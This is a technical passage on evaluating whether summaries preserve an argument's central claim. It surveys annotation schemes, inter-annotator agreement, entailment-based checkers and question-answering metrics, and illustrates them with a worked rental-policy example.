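For a test of a few dozen texts, it is probably best to have two trained readers separately write down each text's central claim, and to check their versions against the author's own statement of it where one exists. For a larger test, a model can write the claims if people write their own for a random sample without seeing the model's. The model should not be one whose summaries are being tested, since it could make the same mistake when stating the claim and when summarizing the text.

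### How annotators mark argument roles

Annotators can label each sentence by its role in the argument instead of writing out the claim. Elaraby and Litman took their reference material from two such projects, one in law and one in science.

*Toward Summarizing Case Decisions via Extracting Argument Issues, Reasons, and Conclusions* (Xu, Savelka and Ashley, 2021) labels sentences from Canadian court decisions as issues, conclusions or reasons. An issue is a legal question the court addressed, a conclusion is its decision on that question, and a reason is a sentence explaining why it decided that way. In a case about a car accident, the issue was the two drivers' claims against each other for damage. The court concluded that the defendant was 10% at fault and the plaintiff 90%, and one reason was that the plaintiff should have done more to avoid the accident.

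Two law students labelled the sentences using an eight-page guide by a law professor. They began with summaries written by legal experts, and met after each batch to settle their differences. For each sentence they had labelled, they searched the full decision for the most similar sentences and gave those the same label. If they found a match, they didn't have to read the rest of the decision. This saved a great deal of work, because the first 574 decisions contained 120,707 sentences and their summaries only 7,484.

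Because of the shortcut, the key also contains only what the human summariser chose to include. If the summariser overlooked an issue, the students probably did too, and a machine summary that mentions it gets no credit for it. This may partly explain why only 7.66% of the text in the full set of 1,049 decisions is labelled. Researchers still use the set as test data, most recently in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026).

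The scientific scheme comes from *An Argument-Annotated Corpus of Scientific Publications* (Lauscher, Glavaš and Ponzetto, 2018), which covers 40 computer graphics papers. It labels own claims, which are about the authors' own work; background claims, which are about the field or other people's work; and data, which are facts offered as evidence, including citations and figures. Under the instructions in *Annotating Arguments in Scientific Publications* (2018), annotators read the whole paper and then go through it sentence by sentence, skipping the abstract. They can test whether a statement is a claim by putting "we think that" in front of it.

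These labels don't identify a paper's central claim, because the average paper has 136 claims labeled as its own. Lauscher and colleagues also used PageRank, an algorithm that ranks items by the links pointing to them, to find the most heavily supported claim in each paper, but in 30 of the 40 papers this was a background claim. Elaraby and Litman kept only sentences that earlier annotators had rated as very relevant to a summary.

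The scheme also separates a claim from its limits. In "For small deformations, both algorithms produce similar results", annotators are told to label "small deformations" as data and the rest as an own claim. A tester who scored only own claims would accept a summary that said the algorithms always produce similar results. The scheme also has no label for a claim's strength, because annotators found no qualifiers in a pilot round. A tester who wants a five-field record from these annotations has to add the scope and strength by hand.

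### How far trained readers agree

Readers agree fairly well on which sentences contain claims, but less well on what those claims are. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (Verma, Lüking and colleagues, 2026), specialists annotated sentences from papers on sentiment analysis. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.80 on whether a sentence contained a claim, about 0.65 on the claim's subject and object, and 0.46 on the relation between them. For a sentence in which one kind of information "complements well with" another, one annotator chose the relation "is suited for", another "is comparable to" and a third "other". A majority vote of three language models matched the human majority on which sentences contained claims about as well as the least consistent annotator matched the other two, but the models tended to find too many claims.

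Legal readers do about as well on similar tasks. Xu and colleagues' students reached a kappa of 0.71 on the summaries and agreed least on reasons. Xu and Ashley's *Multi-Granularity Argument Mining in Legal Texts* reports, for all 1,049 cases, 0.73 on the summaries and 0.60 on the full decisions, where a summary sentence often has no single counterpart. In *LexIssue* (2026), two experts identifying the disputed issues in Chinese civil cases reached 0.69. Deciding which argument matters most seems harder. Two research assistants in the persuadability study reached only 0.42 on the type of the main argument.

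A claim's strength is also hard to label, even for models given identical instructions. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), seven models classified 186 claims by the kind of causal evidence each claim's wording required. Agreement between the models (alpha) was 0.56, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Training helps annotators agree. Over five practice rounds, Lauscher and colleagues' annotators raised their agreement on exactly matching passages from an F1 of 0.20 to 0.60. Each of the other 35 papers then went to a single annotator, so agreement on most of the collection is unknown.

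Disagreement limits what any score can show. If two readers name the same claim in 80% of texts, a summariser that always conveys one reader's choice will score only about 80% against the other's key. Errors in the key also make good and bad systems look more alike. Suppose that the key is wrong for a random share *e* of the texts, and that every summary conveys either the true claim or the wrong one, but not both. A system that conveys the true claim in a share *p* of its summaries then scores

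*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*.

If a fifth of the keys are wrong, a system that keeps the claim 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that keeps it 70% of the time scores 62%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. If readers regularly mistook an opening complaint for the central claim, summary B would score higher than summary A.

Testers should therefore have two people write each key and publish how often they agree. Many legal studies use a single annotator or don't report agreement, according to *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025). Judgements of whether two claims match are more reliable as a yes or no than on a finer scale. When two researchers in Kim and colleagues' study compared pairs of main arguments, they reached a kappa of 0.61 with four degrees of overlap and 0.80 with two. Where the two people's claims don't match,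 the tester can accept either one or report those texts separately. Deleting those texts would raise the agreement figure but also remove the ones that are hardest to summarise.

### Implied, multiple and ironic claims

Many authors never state their central claim. Syed and colleagues compared 200 ChangeMyView posts with their titles. They found the title's claim word for word in 12.8% of the posts and paraphrased in 24.1%. In 57.8%, a reader had to infer it, so copying the most important sentence would have given the wrong central claim for most of the posts.

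An inferred claim can easily go too far or not far enough. One of their examples is a text about how caffeine releases fat as fuel and raises performance by 12%. "Caffeine is good" and "Caffeine improves physical performance" both follow from it, but only the second gives a reader much information about the argument. If the rental passage ended at sentence 5, a reader could infer that the columnist opposes a general ban, but not that the columnist wants a cap on licences. The key should then record only the opposition to a general ban and list the sentences that support that inference. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) similarly lets legal annotators mark an unstated premise and insert a missing intermediate conclusion.

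Other texts have several claims of equal weight. The 430 cases in *LexIssue* contain 1,303 disputed issues, about three per case. Each issue needs its own record, and the tester has to decide before scoring whether a summary must convey all of them. The guide must also explain how to count claims. The two assistants in the persuadability study found the same number of arguments in only one text out of 50, because one of them divided the texts more coarsely. A workable rule is to write one record for each question the writer sets out to answer. "Cap licences" and "don't ban rentals" belong in one record under this rule, because both answer the question of what the council should do.

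Irony can reverse the stance. Suppose the columnist had ended with "By all means ban rentals, and let the other districts pay for it." Read literally, this supports a ban. The record should give the intended stance and note that the wording is ironic, so that the tester can check whether an automatic scorer took it literally. There is little evidence on how reliably annotators handle such texts. Syed and colleagues excluded a debate site partly because of its sarcasm.

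Finally, a text may argue for something other than what its author meant. In 5.3% of the ChangeMyView posts, the title's claim could not be derived from the post. Some of these writers may have left out a step, and others may have argued for a different point without noticing. A summariser has only the text to work from, so the key should state what a careful reader would take the text to argue, and the author's intended claim should be recorded separately. If a summary matches the key but not the author's intended claim, the problem is probably in the source text.

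## Testing with entailment models

Most metrics that use an NLI model check only whether the source entails the summary, so summary B passes. A tester who has written a reference claim can also check whether the summary entails that claim.

### How SummaC turns sentence pairs into a score

Early attempts gave an NLI model the whole document and the whole summary at once. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, cite an accuracy of 52% for this approach, barely better than guessing. They attribute this to the length of the texts, since NLI models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences. In their example, nothing in a four-sentence document supports the last sentence of its three-sentence summary, yet the model, given both texts whole, put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

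SummaC compares sentences instead:

1. Split the source into *M* sentences and the summary into *N*.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair, with the source sentence as the premise. This fills a matrix in which *E*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*.
3. For each summary sentence, keep only the highest probability in its column, which belongs to the source sentence that supports it best.
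4. Average these *N* values.

The score is (1/*N*) Σ*ⱼ* max*ᵢ* *E*(*i*, *j*). In the example, the highest values for the three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. Without its unsupported sentence, it would score 0.985.

This version needs no training beyond the NLI model's own, but it relies on the highest number in each column, which can come from one pair that the model misjudged. The convolution version uses the whole column by sorting the probabilities into bins and counting how many fall in each. With five bins, a column of 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 becomes the counts 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. A small trained layer converts the counts into a score for the sentence, and the sentence scores are again averaged. The released version has 50 bins and was trained on 10,000 summaries, some with errors that a program had inserted.

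The convolution version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported texts that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it catches, so guessing gives 50%. Neither version accounts for which source sentence supplied the support, so a match with a background sentence counts as much as a match with the thesis.

### What AlignScore, MiniCheck and FActScore added

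AlignScore, from 2023, also takes the best match for each summary sentence and then averages the scores, but it compares each sentence with passages of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of single sentences. A longer passage can contain all the support for a summary sentence that combines several neighbouring source sentences. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) reports that AlignScore's training data came from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification.

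*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) uses synthetic data to train a small model to check every fact in a claim and combine evidence from different sentences. Existing NLI datasets seldom require either. In one of the paper's two methods for generating data, GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, and then a document containing all the pairs. Leaving one sentence out of a pair gives a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. Trained on about 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an NLI dataset, a model with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost.

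In one of their examples, a summary of an interview states that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview had conceded the point about weather ("Weather, I understand") and disputed only the point about labour. The summary sentence contains four atomic facts, and the source contradicts one of them. A checker that compares only the general meaning of the sentence with the source will accept it.

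In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a language model breaks a text into atomic facts, a checker marks each as supported or not, and the score is the supported share. A sentence that is only partly right gets partial credit, and 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies were of this kind. The score assumes that every fact matters equally, that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because these assumptions roughly hold there. The first assumption fails for an argument, because its central claim matters more than its background, and the third is less secure whenever the argument's author concedes a point to the other side. FActScore also measures precision but not recall, and Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts.

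### Scoring summaries A and B

The table applies SummaC's method to the rental passage, after splitting A and B into single facts as FActScore does. All the probabilities are illustrative values that an NLI model could plausibly produce, not actual model output.

| Source sentence | A: cap licences in two districts | A: don't ban rentals | A: the harm is local | B: rentals push up rents | B: rentals draw noise complaints | B: several cities have banned them |
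|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rents | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2. Noise | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 3. Bans elsewhere | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 4. Two districts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5. Lost income | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 6. Recommendation | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| **Highest** | **0.97** | **0.98** | **0.45** | **0.98** | **0.75** | **0.91** |

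A scores (0.97 + 0.98 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.80 and B scores (0.98 + 0.75 + 0.91) / 3 = 0.88. With yes-or-no verdicts, as in FActScore, and a cutoff of 0.5, the gap widens to 67% against 100%. A loses because "the harm is local" is loosely worded. If A stopped before "because", it would score 0.975 and win. The ranking depends on how carefully A words a reason, and B's omission of the recommendation doesn't affect its score.

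The scores also depend on how the text is split. As written, each summary is one sentence, and no single sentence of the passage entails all of B. SummaC might therefore give B about 0.1 and A about 0.6. A is the better summary, but it would score higher only because B combines three supported facts in one sentence. AlignScore would probably not have this problem, since the whole passage fits into one of its premises.

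### The strongest checkers in late 2026

SummaC, AlignScore and the original MiniCheck are now mainly of historical interest. The usual test for their successors is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. In 2024, LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranked Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B first, with a balanced accuracy of 77.4%.

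As of 15 November 2026, the best published average was 79.5%, for Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, followed by Cloudflare's Clef at 79.0%. Both are "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability and write no text. These figures come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Hobbs and Hinson sell a checker that combines three models, and it scored 79.51%, a statistical tie with the leader. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a small model, with one billion parameters, that reasons before it answers.

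Two years of work have therefore added about two points. Some of the remaining error may lie in the labels, since Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaithLens* that annotators often disagree about such cases. Their 8-billion-parameter checker explains its verdicts, which helps a person reviewing a rejected summary. They report that it beats GPT-5.2, but on a different set of twelve tasks, so its score can't be ranked with those on the leaderboard.

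A checker can average near 80% and still accept many unsupported claims. One of the commercial decision models inside GauntletScore, used alone, accepted 89% of supported claims but caught only 67% of unsupported ones. The combined system accepted 82% and caught 77%. The dataset closest to ordinary summary testing pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences. Its unsupported summaries are typically mostly right, with one wrong detail. Of the 57 unsupported summaries, the single model caught 21 and the combined system caught 33, even though the combined system scored highest on that dataset.

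In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo had similar balanced accuracy but often flagged different claims. On 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either model were flagged by both. All five checkers in the study relied on shared wording. In summarisation data, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their word pairs from the source, and they tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased heavily. This makes them poorly suited to the errors that matter here, because a summary that copies a sentence but leaves out "in the two districts" or "may" still shares most of its wording with the source.

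*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports that an NLI model had similar trouble with attribution, often treating the content of an accusation or reported statement as fact. It made the same mistake with expectations, such as a man anticipating cold weather on a trip. On summaries of clinical trials, *Faithful by Design* (2026) found practically no correlation (−0.058) between average entailment and scores for unsupported claims, and recommends using NLI metrics only for screening.

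### What happens on long documents

Nearly nine in ten test claims in LLM-AggreFact have sources under 800 words. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six metrics on much longer texts. They used human-written summaries of 260 science fiction stories, 351 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 100 sets of computer science papers. The sources averaged between about 6,000 and 15,000 tokens. Most of the metrics can't process texts that long, so the researchers retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, along with their neighbours. They kept each summary sentence's best score and averaged these scores over the summary.

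GPT-4o then rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its factual consistency: paraphrasing it, simplifying its sentences, swapping in synonyms, reducing its vocabulary, making it more concise, introducing equivalent negations ("not inexpensive" for "expensive"), and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. A reliable metric should score each rewrite about the same as the original summary. The table shows four of the rewrites for the legal judgments, where scores changed most.

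| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | More concise | Negations | Unrelated source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (7B) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC, average version | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC, convolution version | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
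| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

*Mean scores on summaries of legal judgments. UniEval answers yes-or-no questions about a summary, and BARTScore estimates how likely a language model would be to write the summary after reading the source.*

Paraphrasing alone lowered the scores from AlignScore and the convolution version of SummaC by about a quarter to a third. On the stories and the computer science papers, it changed no metric's mean score by more than 0.04, though increases and decreases can cancel out in a mean.

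Scores dropped most on summaries rewritten with negations. Mujahid and colleagues treat these drops as a failure of the metrics, but some of the rewrites changed the meaning. In one of their printed examples, the original states that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the "equivalent" version states that they do not. A good checker should give that version a lower score. The researchers also ran an NLI check and found more contradictions in the negated summaries than in the others. They argue that a sentence can look contradictory by itself while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning, but nobody checked the rewrites by hand. The halved scores of MiniCheck and UniEval may therefore be partly correct.

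The most useful result for testing central claims came from inserting a sentence unrelated to the main ideas. This made the summary worse but raised the scores from AlignScore, BARTScore and both versions of SummaC on all three datasets. Averaging explains much of the increase. The legal summaries have about four sentences, so if they average 0.38, adding a sentence with a perfect score would raise the average to about 0.50. The average version of SummaC gave 0.48. A summariser that copied background at random could improve its score in the same way. Only MiniCheck's score fell on the legal texts, and it rose slightly on the other two datasets.

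The absolute scores mean little, so a pass mark that works for one kind of text and one setting can't simply carry over to another. The average version of SummaC gave the expert-written story summaries a mean score of 0.13. AlignScore's mean for the legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when the researchers added two neighbouring sentences on each side of the retrieved one.

Scores in the legal and fiction datasets also fell for summary sentences that resembled many parts of the source at once. Central claims often do this because they condense a whole argument, so these metrics may be least reliable on the sentence a tester cares about most. The computer science papers showed the opposite pattern for several metrics, perhaps because different papers repeated the same point. The study had no human judgments of consistency, so it measures the metrics' stability but not their accuracy. It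 also predates the decision models.

### Reversing the test

When the summary is the premise and the reference claim is the hypothesis, the length of the source no longer matters, because the source isn't part of the model's input. In Zhang and Bansal's version of this test, an off-the-shelf model did best when they used its predicted class (entailed, neutral or contradicted), while one they had trained further on human labels usually did best when they used its probabilities. A tester without labelled data should probably start with the predicted classes.

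For the rental passage, the hypothesis is "The council should cap rental licences in the two districts and not ban rentals". A entails it. B and C are neutral, which marks an omission. A summary that said "The council should ban rentals" would contradict it, which marks a reversal. Many newer checkers can't distinguish omissions from reversals because they follow MiniCheck in merging "neutral" and "contradicted" into "unsupported". With such a checker, the tester can run "The council should ban rentals" as a second hypothesis to see whether the summary supports the opposite view.

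D is a harder case because it entails the reference claim even though it misreports the columnist. If all cities should cap all rentals, then this council should cap them in these two districts. A wider claim generally entails a narrower one, and a firm claim entails a hedged one. The next table shows the answers a perfect judge of entailment would give in each direction.

| Error | Does the source entail the summary? | Does the summary entail the reference claim? |
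|---|---|---|
| Claim omitted (B) | Yes | No |
| Claim reversed | No | No, it contradicts it |
| Scope widened (D) | No | Yes |
| Scope narrowed to one district | Yes | No |
| Hedge removed ("causes" for "may cause") | No | Yes |
| Hedge added ("may cause" for "causes") | Yes | No |
| Emphasis shifted (enoxaparin beats aspirin, for aspirin does worse than enoxaparin) | Yes | Yes |

A summary should pass the entailment test in both directions. Only a shift of emphasis would then go undetected. For example, a summary that gives five sentences to the concessions and one to the recommendation would still pass, because the reversed test checks whether the claim is present, not how prominent it is.

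NLI models make mistakes, and the forward test is least reliable when a summary copies a sentence but drops a word. The tester can rely on it less by turning the fields of the reference record into separate hypotheses. "The council should cap rental licences" and "The council should not ban rentals" test the proposition and the stance. "The cap should apply only in the two districts" tests the scope, and D fails it because of the word "only". "The study shows an association but does not establish a cause" tests a hedge. Separate hypotheses also show which part of a claim is missing, whereas a single long one returns "neutral" whether the summary lacks one part or all of them. There seems to be no published test of this method on scope or hedges.

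A summary may also spread the claim over several sentences: "The council could ban rentals or cap licences. The columnist prefers the second, and only where rents have risen, which is in two districts." Neither sentence entails the whole claim, so a program that looks for the best single sentence would mark the claim as missing. The premise should therefore be the complete summary. This brings back the problem SummaC was meant to solve, that NLI models misjudge long premises, but a summary is far shorter than a document, and MiniCheck's training covers evidence from several sentences. Reported speech can also cause errors, because a model that treats reported statements as facts may accept "Landlords want the council to cap licences in the two districts and not ban rentals", which doesn't report the columnist's view.

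Before relying on a checker, the tester can measure these weaknesses on a dozen or so texts. For each text, the tester writes one good summary and a separate summary for each error in the table, then runs the checker in both directions and counts how often its answers match.

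## Testing with questions and answers

A reader of a good summary should be able to answer questions about the source, and a program can test this. It generates questions from one of the two texts, answers them from both, and compares the answers. Questions from the summary test factual consistency, because a different answer from the source suggests an error in the summary. Questions from the source test coverage, because a question that can't be answered from the summary points to something left out.

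### The metrics of 2020 and 2021

Four early metrics set the pattern, though newer methods have since replaced them. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced QAGS, which works in three steps:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a model writes questions that have these phrases as answers. The program keeps the 20 most probable questions.
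2. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
3. The program compares each pair of answers by F1 over their words, which is 1 if the words are the same and 0 if they have none in common.

The score is the average, over all the questions, of the F1 between the answer from the source and the answer from the summary. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments of consistency, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap metric. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, which reword their sources much more, the correlation was only 0.17. Wang and colleagues checked 400 of the BBC questions by hand and found that the model had answered about a third of them incorrectly from the article. For another 8%, both answers were correct but worded too differently to match under F1.

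FEQA (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) also starts from names and noun phrases in the summary. It treats each phrase as the correct answer, so it runs its answering model only on the source. Its scores correlated with human judgments at 0.32 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.26 on BBC articles. These figures can't be ranked against those for QAGS, because Durmus and colleagues scored single sentences and left out those copied from the source, which are the easiest to judge.

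Summary B of the rental passage would pass both tests. The question "What do residents complain of?" has the same answer in B and in the passage, and neither metric includes questions about anything that B omits. Wang and colleagues state that QAGS doesn't measure recall.

QuestEval adds the missing direction. In Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, precision is much the same calculation as in QAGS, and recall uses questions written from the source:

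recall = Σ *W*(*q*) × *P*(the summary answers *q*) / Σ *W*(*q*).

*W*(*q*) is a weight between 0 and 1 for the importance of question *q*. A classifier learns the weights from news articles with human-written summaries by predicting which questions can be answered from the human summary. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Learned weights made little difference on news. They raised the correlation with human ratings of relevance from 0.375 to 0.392 and lowered the correlation with ratings of consistency from 0.437 to 0.420.

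The recall formula gives credit for any answer, right or wrong. Scialom and colleagues chose this so that "ACL" would count as a match for "Association for Computational Linguistics", and they acknowledge the drawback. A summary that said "The council should ban rentals" would get full recall on the question of what the council should do, even if the source recommended something else.

In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested which components of such metrics mattered. They went back to using questions from the summary alone, found the best combination of components, and then replaced one component at a time.

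| Change to the best version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Ask only about named entities, not all noun phrases | 66.4% |
| Use the weakest question-writing model | 67.0% |
| Stop checking whether questions are answerable | 67.4% |
| Require answers to match exactly | 68.4% |
| Use the weakest question-answering model | 75.7% |

*Results on the validation data of the SummaC benchmark.*

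The choice of questions mattered far more than the skill of the model answering them. On the test data, QAFactEval reached 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval and 74.3% for the convolution version of SummaC. But one of the six datasets originally counted omissions as errors, and Fabbri and colleagues relabelled those summaries as consistent. The relabelling is correct for a consistency metric, but it means that a metric could get a perfect score on this benchmark while passing every summary like B.

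### Why so few questions reach the conclusion

All four metrics build questions around noun phrases, names or single nouns. Sentence 6 of the rental passage reads "The council should cap licences in the two districts and not ban rentals", and its nouns give questions such as these:

- Who should cap licences in the two districts?
- What should the council cap?
- What should the council not ban?

Each question contains part of the recommendation and asks for a detail. The words "should", "cap" and "not ban" express the columnist's position, but none of them is the answer to any question.

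A question-and-answer test can miss even a reversal of the central claim. Suppose the source says the council should not ban rentals, but the summary says "The council should ban rentals". From the summary, a program would generate the question "What should the council ban?" and expect the answer "rentals". Because the source contains the words "ban rentals", an answering model might wrongly return "rentals", and the summary would get full marks. The correct response is that the source gives no answer. In a hand check of 100 FEQA questions, the answering model responded correctly 78% of the time.

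### Scoring the rental passage

Questions drawn from the source work better when there is one for each sentence rather than one for each noun. The table shows which questions each summary answers.

| Question | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What do short-term rentals do to rents in the old town? | | Yes | | |
| 2. What do residents there complain of? | | Yes | | |
| 3. How have several cities responded? | | Yes | | |
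| 4. How widespread is the rent rise? | Loosely | | | |
| 5. What would a ban cost other districts? | | | | |
| 6. What should the council do? | Yes | | | Yes, but too broadly |
| **Unweighted recall** | **2/6** | **3/6** | **0/6** | **1/6** |

With equal weights, B scores highest, as it did when each sentence counted as one fact. If question 6 has weight *w* and the others have weight 1, A scores (1 + *w*)/(5 + *w*) and B scores 3/(5 + *w*), so A scores higher than B when *w* is greater than 2. At *w* = 5, A scores 0.60, D scores 0.50 and B scores 0.30.

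Weighting corrects the ranking, but B still gets nearly a third of the marks for background that misleads its reader. QuestEval's weights come from a classifier trained on news summaries, and there is no particular reason to expect it to favour the recommendation in an opinion column. Scialom and colleagues say users can replace the weights to suit a purpose, and give the example of a contract whose buyer and seller want to know different things. A tester who already has a reference claim can report question 6 separately.

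### What language models have changed

Since 2025, a single general-purpose model has often replaced the separately trained ones. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo writes yes-or-no questions from the summary and answers them from both texts. The questions are no longer restricted to nouns, so "Should the council ban rentals?" can test the verb directly. Yes-or-no answers are also easy to compare. But the questions still come from the summary, so B still passes.

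*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write 6 to 12 questions from the source, including "how" and "why" questions, and rank them by importance. Coverage is the share of these questions that can be answered from the summary. On government reports, the coverage score had a rank correlation of 0.52 with human judgments, while QuestEval's was −0.36, meaning QuestEval tended to give worse summaries higher scores. The test used only 17 reports and 12 summarisers. The results also depend on the number of questions. On scientific papers, the correlation was 0.67 with 3 to 6 questions and 0.39 with 9 to 15.

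Three people then checked the questions. They judged that 92% asked for key information, but that only 60% of the sets covered every key aspect a summary should address. Nguyen and colleagues don't report which aspects were missing. Sensible questions can evidently still miss an important aspect, and for an argument that could be its conclusion.

In Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, GPT-4.1 writes the questions and expected answers before seeing any summary, and labels each question as a main point or a supporting detail. The Question Preservation Score is

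(main questions answered / all main questions) × (1 − supporting questions answered / all supporting questions).

The second factor penalises summaries that use their space on detail. On a set of contracts, eight models' scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.75, while a model's direct ratings of how free their summaries were of invented content differed by only 0.002. A wide range makes models easier to rank but doesn't show that the ranking is right. Fahimi and colleagues leave the comparison with human preferences to future work.

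If question 6 is the only main question for the rental passage, B scores 0 × (1 − 3/5) = 0, as a tester would want. A scores 1 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.8, and D scores 1. A loses marks for giving a reason, while D loses nothing for extending the recommendation to every city, because the prompt covers only whether a reader could answer the question from the summary, not whether the answer would be correct. The ranking of A and D depends on which questions the model labels as main. If questions 4 and 5 also count as main, A scores 0.67 and D 0.33.

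### Whether models know what is important

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) gives some reason to distrust such labels. Trienes and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise each document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, assuming that a model with less space drops the least important content first. The documents were abstracts of medical trials, related-work sections of papers on language technology, discussion sections of astrophysics papers, and meeting transcripts.

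For each type of document, GPT-4o wrote questions that most documents of that type answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" Another model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims. A summary's score on a question is the share of those claims that it entails. This avoids QuestEval's problem, because a summary gets no credit for a wrong answer.

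Even 10-word summaries of trials tended to state what the study was about, whereas study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. When a model repeated the task, its ranking of the questions by priority hardly changed (a correlation of 0.98 on average).

Eighteen experts then rated the importance of the questions in their own fields from 1 to 5. The priorities in the models' summaries matched these ratings only weakly. Llama 3.1 70B had the best correlation, at 0.35. GPT-4o's was 0.25, barely above the 0.22 of a baseline that selected text at random. For example, physicians rated the statistical results of a trial 5, but the priority of those results in the summaries was equivalent to a rating of 2.5.

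Asking a model directly to rate how important each question was worked better. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.53 with the experts' ratings, but only at 0.50 with its own summaries. A model can therefore rate a question as important and still write a summary that doesn't answer it.

These figures partly reflect disagreement among the experts. The average correlation between their ratings was 0.60 on meetings but only 0.16 on astrophysics. The comparison also used the 200-word summaries, and the trial abstracts averaged only 290 words, so summaries of them had little to leave out. People's ratings of importance may also differ from what they would put in their own summaries. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones. Still, a tester who lets a model choose the important questions should compare its choices with a person's on a sample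 of texts.

### Fixed questions about the claim

The tester can avoid the problem of choosing questions by asking the same five about every argument. These questions match the fields of the reference record, which contains the expected answers.

| Question | Expected answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the author propose? | A cap on rental licences | Correct | Not stated | Not stated | Correct |
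| For whom, and where? | The council, in the two districts | Correct | Not stated | Not stated | Wrong: all cities |
| How surely? | Firmly, without a hedge | Correct | Not stated | Not stated | Correct |
| Against what alternative? | A ban | Correct | Not stated | Not stated | Correct |
| For what reason? | The rent rise is confined to two districts, and a ban would cost others income | Partly | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

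The person or model answering must see only the summary, and "not stated" must be an allowed answer. Each summary of a text needs a different reader, because a person can't forget one summary before reading the next. A model needs a fresh conversation for each summary. The questions shouldn't hint at the answers, as "Why does the author oppose a ban?" does by revealing the author's position. A model may already know a published text or guess its conclusion from the topic, so the tester should also ask the questions once without any summary and count the correct answers.

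B and C have the same results in this table, although B is more misleading. Asking readers "If you had to guess, would the author support a ban?" would distinguish them. Readers of B would probably say yes, while readers of C would have little basis for a guess. These guesses belong in a separate column because they measure the impression a summary leaves rather than what it states.

Someone then has to compare the answers with the key. A prompt in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) has a useful procedure for this. The model finds the part of a summary that addresses the same matter as a given claim, restates it in its own words, and judges whether a reader would come away believing the claim or something incompatible with it. It calls the summary's statement and the claim different only if they can't both be true. By that standard D doesn't conflict with the reference claim,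 so a separate question has to test scope, just as a separate hypothesis does in an entailment test.

Like the entailment tests, the five questions don't detect a shift of emphasis. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) uses a fixed list of yes-or-no questions for a judge with access to both texts. One is whether the summary reflects the relative importance of the source's key points. Another is whether it turns a possibility into a definite fact, which provides a second check on the "how surely" answer.

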